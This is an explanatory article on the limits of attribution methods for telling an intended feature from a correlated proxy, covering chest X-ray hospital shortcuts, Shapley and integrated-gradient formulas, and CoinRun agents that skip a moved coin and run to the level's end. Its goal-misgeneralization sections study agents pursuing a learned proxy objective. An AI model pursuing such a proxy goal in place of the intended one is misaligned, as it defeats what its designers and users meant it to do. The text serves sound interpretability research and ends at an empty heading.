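# When attribution cannot tell an intended feature from a correlated proxy

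## What does an attribution method claim, and what is a correlated proxy?

An attribution method gives each part of a model's input, or each feature inside the model, a score for its contribution to the model's output. Researchers developed these methods because a neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why it gave a particular answer. When the input is an image, software can overlay the scores in colour to produce an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency or importance map.

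People use these maps to check whether a model has learned what it was meant to learn. A pneumonia detector whose map is bright over the lungs may have learned to recognise pneumonia, but it may instead have learned some other feature that often appeared with the disease in the training images.

In chest X-ray data, the hospital can be a correlated proxy for pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1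 is perfect.) A separate network, trained only to identify the source of an X-ray, was right on more than 99.9% of the images from both places, and its heatmaps were bright over a metal token that technicians place in the corner.

Those heatmaps come from the hospital-naming network, so they do not show what the pneumonia network used. The team got better evidence from an experiment that changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the pneumonia network scored 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score at the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the score in Indiana fell to 0.641.

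### Intended features, proxies and reliance

The intended feature is the one the designers want the model to use, here the visible signs of pneumonia in the lungs. A proxy is a different feature that was correlated with the intended one in training, such as the marks of a particular hospital. Proxies are also called spurious signals, shortcuts or nuisances.

Medical images contain many proxies. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so drains often appear in X-rays with that diagnosis. A model that learned to detect drains could miss patients who have not yet been treated. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a model trained on medical images and reports. Their evidence is weak because the AUC was only slightly higher for patients with drains (0.840) than for those without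 (0.812), and three of five images they inspected had a visible drain despite the label "no drain". *RoentMod*, a tool that adds a chosen disease finding to a real X-ray, allows a more direct test. Its developers used the edited images to show that several current X-ray models use signs of one disease as a shortcut for detecting another.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) contains a formal definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and writes $y$ for the correct answer. The two parts satisfy

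$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

Under this definition, the spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides during training, but adds none afterwards. The definition fits the hospital example well, but it leaves out a proxy that merely duplicates the intended feature. If the signs in the lungs settled the diagnosis completely, a token present in exactly the same images would add no information, but a model could still learn the token instead. Here, "proxy" covers both cases.

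A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) measured reliance in ship classifiers. A ship's type shows mainly in its superstructure, such as the deck cranes of a bulk carrier, while hulls look much alike. In one test, they tinted the hulls red or blue so that the colour matched the label in 90% of the training images. They then recoloured the hulls in test images and counted how often this flipped a correct prediction.

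They ran this test on networks with the same architecture and task. Ordinary training left some dependent on the planted colour, and corrective training reduced that dependence in others by varying amounts. Networks with higher flip rates were less accurate on images where the shortcut misleads (correlation −0.97 over 35 configurations).

Networks like these are called matched models. They share an architecture and a task, but one is trained to rely on a known feature and the other is not. Because the researchers planted this reliance, they know the right answer beforehand. The benchmark in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) also uses planted reliance. It contains 130 object-recognition models covering 18 kinds of reliance, and the strength of each can be adjusted.

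### How the main attribution methods work

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the output score under study, such as the score for "pneumonia", and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the input features, such as pixels.

**Gradient methods** take the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A large slope for feature $i$ means that a small change in that feature changes the output a lot. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. Grad-CAM, a common method for images, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarser map. Slopes can mislead because they describe the function only near the current input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a mathematical survey of the field, gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The output there is 0.993, all of it due to $x$,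 but the slope is only 0.034 because the curve has levelled off.

**Integrated gradients** avoids this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, such as a black or blurred image, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, so with a reference of zero the levelled-off feature gets its full 0.993. But the scores depend on the reference, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, a reference of $(0, 0)$ gives each feature a score of a half, while a reference of $(1, 0)$ gives the whole score to $x_2$ because only $x_2$ differs between the two points.

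**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payout among players. Let $N$ be the set of all features, and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the amount that feature $i$ adds to a set that lacks it. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The score is therefore the feature's average contribution when features are added in random order. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, so tools such as SHAP often approximate the score. The user must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent, and the usual definitions give different scores when features are correlated.

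**Occlusion** covers a patch $p$ of the input, with grey for example, and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced}).$$

This is a real experiment on the model, but an X-ray with a grey square resembles nothing in the training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) begins with the output score and passes it backwards through the network one layer at a time. In its basic form, each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection:

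$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores on the input add up to the output.

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences among attribution methods to five choices made by the user or the software developer: what counts as the absence of a feature, which reference input to compare with, what path to take between the reference and the input, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to pass back through the network. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Two maps of the same prediction may disagree simply because they measure different things, so comparing them is informative about the model only if both were made with the same choices.

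### What the scores can support

Discussions of attribution often run together three claims:

- the output changes when this feature changes;
- the model has learned this feature as the basis of its answer;
- the model pursues this objective.

If covering the lungs in one X-ray lowered the pneumonia network's score, that would support the claim that the output changes with the feature, for that image and that kind of alteration. It is a much stronger claim that the network has learned to base its answer on the signs of pneumonia. This implies that the network would still answer correctly at a hospital with different equipment, where the old proxy is missing or its correlation with pneumonia is reversed. Claims about objectives arise mostly for systems that choose actions, such as an agent trained to collect the coin in the video game CoinRun. They concern which outcome the agent would pursue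 in unfamiliar surroundings.

Attribution is evidence at most for the claim that the output changes when the feature changes, and even that use needs care. On the levelled-off curve, the slope is near zero even though the feature accounts for the whole output. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading a score as the amount the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. The remaining question is when attribution can support a claim about what a model has learned or what objective it pursues.

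Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make similar distinctions for research on the internal workings of language models, using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a model's internal activations predict when it will refuse, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from them. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the edit has an effect under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would hold for new kinds of attack.

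Many people adopt the stronger reading without noticing. According to *Feature salience* (2026), users commonly assume that a feature with a high score must be informative for the task. It cites a well-known case from 2019, in which an LRP map for a classifier of cars and horses highlighted a photographer's watermark that turned out to be specific to one class. The highlighting and the watermark's link to one class were separate observations, but together they made a persuasive story that LRP can systematically reveal what a model has learned.

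### Why high accuracy cannot choose between the features

Ordinary testing may not reveal which feature a model uses, because a model that uses the proxy may make no mistakes on data like the training data. Suppose the intended feature and the proxy always occur together in the available examples. A rule that uses the intended feature and a rule that uses the proxy then give the same answer on every example, so any score computed from those answers is the same for both.

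*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of this. Each image has three handwritten digits. The first determines which of the other two counts, and the label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, ink colour followed the digit's value, with large digits near red and small ones near green. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, for instance by recolouring it, the networks' answers differed from those of the intended rule on 26% of the edits, exactly as often as the answers of a rule based only on ink colour.

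The paper also proves that more data of the same kind cannot help. Two rules can fit all the data but give different answers on some share of the possible edits. A learner that sees only the data cannot tell which rule is true, and its answer on each disputed edit must contradict at least one of them. So for one of the two rules, it will be wrong, on average, on at least half of the disputed edits. This bound holds for any number of examples. The error depends on which combinations of features occur in the data. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random colour, the error on edits fell to 3% as the training set grew.

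Chance can determine which features a model learns when the training data do not. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They found that models that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary starting conditions of training, could learn different shortcuts and behave differently in targeted tests. They distinguish this from cases like the pooled X-rays, where the proxy carries extra information and the most accurate model for the training data has to use it. A designer can partly foresee that kind of failure. When a procedure is underspecified, a good model may be available, but training may return a different one by chance.

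### Discriminative power

Someone who relies on an attribution map needs the tool to have discriminative power, which is how well its output separates models that learned the intended feature from models that learned the proxy. A tool that produces the same map for both kinds of model has no discriminative power, even if the map looks convincing.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They trained two X-ray classifiers on NIH data, tested them on data from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, and measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For their convolutional network, the typical concentration was about 1.6 times that of an evenly spread map, whether the reported finding was correct or false. Concentration separated correct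 findings from false ones no better than guessing at the NIH (AUC 0.484) and Stanford (0.487). It reached 0.618 in Hanoi, where the model's own confidence did better at 0.685. Adding the maps to confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011.

This study compares decisions within one model, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether an attribution map can show which feature a model has learned. A direct test would apply the same attribution method to matched models and check whether a reader can tell which model is which from the maps alone.

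## Why did attribution seem to show that a game agent valued the coin?

In 2020, researchers used attribution to examine a network trained to play a video game called CoinRun. They found a feature that seemed to detect coins, and it raised the network's estimate of its chance of success. Another team later moved the coin elsewhere in the level, and the same network steered its character past it. These networks are small and several years old, but they are still worth studying because researchers can rebuild the game's levels at will and see what the agent follows.

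### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun as a test of how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the agent on contact. A level ends when the agent dies, collects the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward. Software generates each level from a seed number, so the supply is practically unlimited and an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few levels.

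The layout varies between levels, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The intended objective is to collect the coin, but an agent that aimed only to reach the end of the level or touch the wall would earn the same reward.

Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained the 2020 network for about two billion steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The network has no memory and receives one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time. A still image does not show movement, so this version of the game draws two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades of grey give the agent's horizontal and vertical speed.

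The network has two outputs. The policy, or actor, is a set of probabilities for the nine possible actions, and the agent samples its next action from these. The value function, or critic, is a single number that estimates future reward and plays no part in choosing actions during play. Both are computed from the same 512 numbers in the previous layer, but with different weights.

Since the coin is the only reward, the value function has a simple meaning. Each step of delay reduces the reward by a factor of 0.999. If $p$ is the chance of collecting the coin and $T$ is the number of steps until then, the correct value is roughly

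$$V \approx p \times 0.999^{T}.$$

An agent certain to succeed should therefore have a value of about 0.95 when the coin is 51 steps away and about 0.98 when it is 20 steps away. The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200, so $p$ was usually close to 1.

### How the coin feature turned up

Hilton's team could have scored the pixels of the image, but they scored activations in a hidden layer, the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because its features were the easiest to recognise as objects. They used integrated gradients with a reference of zero activation. If $F$ is the part of the network that turns this layer's activations $a$ into the value estimate, the score of activation $k$ is

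$$\phi_k = a_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_k}\, d\alpha.$$

The score is the unit's activation multiplied by the value estimate's average sensitivity to that unit along the path from zero.

The layer has 32 channels at every position in the image, too many numbers to read directly. The team collected attribution scores from a few thousand images in a table, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table as the product of two smaller ones without negative entries. Attribution scores can be negative, so they first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them. The factorization produced a short list of directions, each a weighted mix of channels that tend to receive attribution together. Most of these directions were close to a single channel.

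To find out what each direction detects, the researchers looked at the image patches that activated it most strongly and labelled it by hand. The labels included "Buzzsaw obstacle", "Enemy moving left" and "Coin". They then played back recorded games with each direction's attribution drawn on top in a different colour. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative, which they described as good news and bad news for the agent.

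One incident made the coin label especially persuasive. The value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, though no coin was in view. The team traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network had apparently misidentified as a coin. They also found that the estimate once fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent, grey-blue against a mottled background, as a saw.

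The jump is evidence that the value estimate changes when something like a coin appears, but it is weaker evidence that the network treats the coin as the source of reward. The yellow-brown shape stood beside a wall, just as coins did in training, so the detector may have needed both the shape and the wall. By the formula above, a correct value function would also rise from 0.95 to 0.98 if new information showed that the finish was about 30 steps nearer. Coins are a reliable landmark for the finish in these levels, and a network could use them that way without assigning any value to collecting them.

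The "Coin" label was also incomplete, because the same direction responded strongly to the speed square when it was white, which happens when the agent runs right at full speed. The signs of the scores were sometimes odd too. For example, saws received positive attribution in places. Hilton's team suspected that correlations in the levels were responsible, such as the coin and a long wall always appearing together at the end.

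### Why the team's own check did not cover the coin

Hilton's team did not rely on the pictures alone. They edited the network's weights to remove a direction and then counted how the agent failed. If $v$ is the direction, the edit multiplies the weights of the following layer by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which deletes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They made one edit for saws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each network on 10,000 levels.

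| Network | Killed by a saw | Killed by an enemy moving left | Killed by an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with saws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw direction made deaths by saw about 34 times as common and barely affected the other figures. This is good evidence that the policy relied on that direction to avoid saws. It also relied on other information, since making the saws invisible was much more damaging than removing the direction.

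The team reported no such edit for the coin, and one scored in the same way would probably have been uninformative. An agent has to detect saws to survive them, because they turn up in different places, but it can collect the coin just by running to the end of the level. If the researchers had removed the coin direction and the agent had still completed levels, they could not have told whether the network had other ways of detecting coins or had never needed to detect them. To find out, they would have needed levels in which the coin is somewhere else.

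### What happened when the coin moved

Koch, Langosco and colleagues built those levels for *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained their own agents on 100,000 ordinary levels of CoinRun, using the version in the Procgen collection of games, and then tested them on levels where the coin lay at a random place within reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies competently. They sometimes bumped into the coin on the way, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

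Hilton's network might have been different and really sought the coin, so the team ran that published network on the altered levels too. They reported that it behaved just like their own, heading right and ignoring the coin unless it happened to run into it. They gave no figures for this check, but it means that the mismatch occurred within a single network, where attribution to the value function marked the coin as positive even though the policy did not seek it.

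Researchers now call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact definition. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ another one. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ the altered ones. Write $\pi^{R}$ for a policy that earns as much of $R$ as possible. A policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes if, for some $R'$,

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

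The policy's behaviour fits both rewards in the training levels but only $R'$ in the altered levels. In CoinRun, $R'$ rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level.

A low score on altered levels does not by itself establish this, because the agent might simply have become incompetent. Koch and Langosco's team later expanded their paper and gave it a new title. In that version, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed responses to what it observes:

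$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior weight given to each possible goal or device. The policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward while $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. The measure worked in a small grid world. For an agent that walked efficiently to the goal's former location, the negative log-probability (lower is a better fit) was 14.1 for the goal explanation and 30 for the device explanation. For an agent that got lost and wandered, it was 72 for the goal explanation and 69 for the device explanation.

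This calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the conclusion comes from watching where the agent goes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check on its own agents, measuring how much reward the policy would have earned under the proxy objective on levels where the two objectives conflict. If the proxy reward is high and the true reward is low, incompetence does not explain the failure.

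### Did the policy ignore the coin completely?

When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The gap of 3.63 percentage points leaves a little room for doubt, but they thought it plausible that it came from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In support, they show a level in which the agent has missed the coin and stands at the right-hand wall, jumping up and down forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

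Langosco and colleagues used a fairer baseline, a competent policy for which the coin is invisible. Their agents missed the coin and reached the end somewhat less often than this baseline, even when the coin had never moved in training. So seeing the coin may have slightly influenced the policy. The two baselines differ enough that the results are hard to compare. Neither result is evidence that the coin was the agent's main objective.

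### The value function and the policy learned different proxies

The attribution and the behaviour could both make sense if the value function had learned about the coin and only the policy had not. Koch and Langosco's team investigated this with Hilton's tools. On the altered levels, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and no direction corresponded cleanly to the coin any more. Several directions had coins among their strongest examples, but mixed with saws or patches of coloured ground, and the team called these results somewhat inconclusive. They learned more by plotting the value estimate during one game. The estimate rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than it did near the coin.

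In the expanded paper, Langosco and colleagues made the comparison systematically, recording the value function's average output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The average was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. An average can hide effects in individual images that cancel out, but a value function that had learned to respond to the coin would be unlikely to produce this result.

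The paper also includes attribution maps showing the gradient of the value function with respect to the pixels. The maps highlight the end wall strongly, and occasionally the coin, enemies and saws. The researchers found the signs of the scores hard to interpret, as Hilton's team had, so they considered only their size. They concluded that the maps could show that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. They answered that question directly by adding and removing the coin.

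The value function had therefore learned a proxy of its own, something like "be next to the end wall". To test whether the policy had learned the same proxy, the team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. A policy with the same objective should have stopped there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it and on to the right every time, which showed that the policy's proxy was to move right.

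It may seem odd that two outputs of one network should disagree, especially since the value function helps to train the policy. In PPO, the training signal for an action depends on how things turned out compared with the value function's estimate. For a single step it is

$$\delta_t = r_t + 0.999\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $s_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$. The algorithm combines these terms over later steps and makes actions with a positive total more likely. If $V$ rises as the wall gets closer, then moves to the right tend to have positive totals, and the policy can learn "move right" without learning anything about the wall. Training would not have corrected this. The coin lay next to the wall, and collecting it ended the level, so the agent never reached a place where moving right and staying at the wall were different choices.

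Later work also suggests that the policy and the value function need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the Procgen games to compare agents whose policy and value function share a network with agents in which each has its own. With separate networks, the policy's internal representation carried more information about which action the agent took between one moment and the next, but was less predictive of the next moment's representation. The value function's representation changed in the opposite way.

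An attribution score applies only to the output it was computed for. The evidence about the coin in Hilton's network came mainly from the value function, which does not choose actions. Even if that evidence had been entirely correct, it would not have shown what the policy was doing. The saw edit did provide evidence about the policy, because its effect was measured in deaths, which depend on what the policy does.

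### Hilton's reply

Hilton welcomed the experiments and agreed that the agent's behaviour was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. His objections were about the attempt to explain that behaviour with attribution.

The two teams had used different versions of the game. Hilton's published network was trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey speed squares. For that network, the altered levels therefore differed from the training levels in more than the position of the coin. The missing squares could affect the disputed feature, because the coin direction also responded to one of them.

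He also pointed out that the team had used the altered levels both to calculate the attribution scores and to choose the directions in which to display them. The factorization keeps the directions that account for most of the attribution, so it might have dropped the original coin direction even if that direction still received some attribution in the altered levels. One could test this by choosing the directions on ordinary levels and keeping them fixed when the coin moves.

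If the coin direction did receive a lower score, there could be two reasons, one for each factor in the formula for $\phi_k$. The direction might be less active because the early layers no longer recognise a coin away from its usual wall, in which case the "coin detector" would really detect only coins in a familiar setting. Or it might be as active as before but have less effect on the value estimate, because the later layers respond to it only in the right surroundings. Hilton guessed that both were happening.

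Finally, he pointed out that the patches used to label a direction are the ones that activate it most, so even a small weight on coins can fill the display with coins. In his own work, the top examples for one direction all contained saws, but in actual play the direction often responded to platforms with no saw nearby.

Neither version of the paper reports the checks he proposed, so it remains unknown whether the coin direction in the 2020 network detected coins wherever they were, and whether the policy used it. The behavioural result does not depend on either answer.

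### How much variety separates the coin from the end of the level?

Hilton's team had proposed the diversity hypothesis to explain why they could find readable features at all. It holds that people can usually understand a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects, and the features the team could read detected objects.

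They tested the idea by training networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged what share of each network's features made sense. With 100 levels, an average of about 20% of features made sense, and the agents completed about 63% of levels they had not seen before. With 100,000 levels, those averages rose to about 84% and 99%. The judgments were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess which networks had seen more levels. The team considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

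The more important limit is that the coin's position never varied, however many levels the software generated. As with the coloured digits, more examples of the same kind could not show which feature mattered. The hypothesis also concerns whether people can understand a feature, not whether the policy relies on it. Hilton's network had a direction that people could recognise as "Coin", but its agent still ran past coins.

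When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agents became much better at collecting moved coins, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. This variation was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level at test time.

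Armstrong and colleagues tried to supply the missing information without giving any reward in altered levels. Their agent explored 50 altered levels, and a proprietary algorithm then proposed two candidate rewards, one that matched reaching the right-hand end and one that matched the coin. A person chose between them by looking at a pair of example images. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of altered levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without a human choice, reached 65.42%.

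The 2% figure does not hold for every game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line, so training did not determine whether the agent should pursue the colour or the shape. When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

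## Why can two different models give the same attribution?

In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall appeared together in every training level, and positive attribution to the coin was poor evidence of what the agent pursued. With a real network, it is hard to tell how much of this problem came from the network and how much from the attribution method. Models with two inputs and a one-line formula are easier to analyze because a reader can work out by hand what each model does and what attribution score it receives.

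### Three models that agree on every training level

Let $c$ be 1 when a coin is in view and 0 when it is not, and let $w$ be the same for the end wall. In training the two are always equal, and each is 1 half the time, so the only inputs that occur are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Take three models of the value estimate, on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$f = 10c, \qquad f = 10w, \qquad f = 5c + 5w.$$

All three models output 10 when the coin and the wall are both in view and 0 when neither is, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. When a coin appears without a wall, they output 10, 0 and 5.

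With only two features, the Shapley value of the coin at $(1,1)$ is

$$\phi_c = \tfrac12\big[v(\{c\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{c,w\}) - v(\{w\})\big].$$

The brackets hold the amount that the coin adds when it comes before the wall and when it comes after. The output is 10 when both features are present, and the average output in training is 5 when neither is known. The values of $v(\{c\})$ and $v(\{w\})$ depend on what it means for the other feature to be absent.

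**Conditional Shapley values**, also called observational, replace the absent feature with the values it took in training alongside the known one:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The wall was in view whenever a coin was, so $v(\{c\})$ is 10. By the same reasoning, $v(\{w\})$ is 10. The coin's score is therefore $\tfrac12(10-5) + \tfrac12(10-10) = 2.5$, and the wall's score is also 2.5.

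The conditional averages in this calculation use only inputs that occur in training, and the three models give the same outputs on those inputs. Their conditional Shapley values are therefore identical, so the method cannot distinguish them. The same is true of any two models that agree on the training data, however differently they behave on other inputs.

**Interventional Shapley values**, also called marginal, replace the absent feature with values drawn without regard to the known one:

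$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

For the model $10c$, the output is 10 when the coin is known, regardless of the wall. When only the wall is known, the coin stays at its average, so the output averages 5. The coin's score is therefore $\tfrac12(10-5) + \tfrac12(10-5) = 5$, and the wall's is 0. The same steps give the coin 0 and the wall 5 for $10w$, and give each 2.5 for $5c+5w$.

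The table adds two more models that fit the training data perfectly. The model $10cw$ needs both objects, and $10\max(c,w)$ needs only one of them.

| Model | Output for coin alone | Output for wall alone | Conditional scores (coin, wall) | Interventional scores (coin, wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10c$ | 10 | 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5, 0 |
| $10w$ | 0 | 10 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 5 |
| $5c+5w$ | 5 | 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
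| $10cw$ | 0 | 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| $10\max(c,w)$ | 10 | 10 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Interventional values separate the coin model from the wall model, but at a price. Write $a$ for the output when only the coin is in view and $b$ for the output when only the wall is. For every model that fits the training data,

$$\phi_c = 2.5 + \frac{a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_w = 2.5 - \frac{a-b}{4}.$$

The models differ only in $a$ and $b$, their outputs on two inputs that never occurred in training. Training did not constrain these outputs, and in a real network they may partly be a response to the image being unusual.

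The scores also depend only on the difference between $a$ and $b$, so the last three models in the table get the same scores, although their outputs for a coin alone are 5, 0 and 10. Integrated gradients can also give different models the same scores. With a reference of $(0,0)$, it gives the coin and the wall 5 each for both $5c+5w$ and $10cw$.

### The dispute over which version is right

The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined its scores with conditional averages but approximated them with interventional averages, which are much easier to compute. Later researchers tried to improve the software by estimating the conditional averages more accurately. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that this was a mistake and that the interventional averages were the right quantity to use.

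Their main example is a smaller version of the model $10c$, with two binary features that are always equal and a function that uses only one of them. Conditional Shapley values give the unused feature a non-zero score, so a non-zero score does not imply that the model uses the feature.

They support the interventional version with a causal argument. The inputs to a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the corresponding things in the world. To measure the effect of an input, one should set it by hand and leave the other inputs at their usual distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value that someone sets rather than observes,

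$$\mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

This is the definition of $v(S)$ in the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues compared the two versions on linear models, using artificial data and smartphone motion data, and found smaller errors for the interventional one. The experiment adds little to the argument, because they took the correct score for feature $j$ to be its weight times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what interventional Shapley values are for a linear model.

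Critics of the interventional version object that it evaluates models on impossible data points. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the use. In their example, a bank refuses someone a loan, and the explanation should be true to the model. They trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the features one after another to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking used interventional values. Conditional values had spread credit to features that the model barely used, and changing those had little effect.

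"True to the Model or True to the Data?" illustrates being true to the data with a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. The experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was sparse and linear, a type that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because a gene the model had ignored could still receive credit through its correlations.

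*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a controversy, but Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument when the question is which feature a model relies on. The conditional scores of 2.5 and 2.5 correctly describe the data, in which the coin and the wall are equally informative, but we can't tell from them which of the two the model uses.

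Chen and colleagues point out that the two definitions of $v(S)$ agree when the features are independent. That would be true here if all four combinations of coin and wall were equally common, and none of the inputs would then fall outside the training distribution.

### One internal feature for two objects

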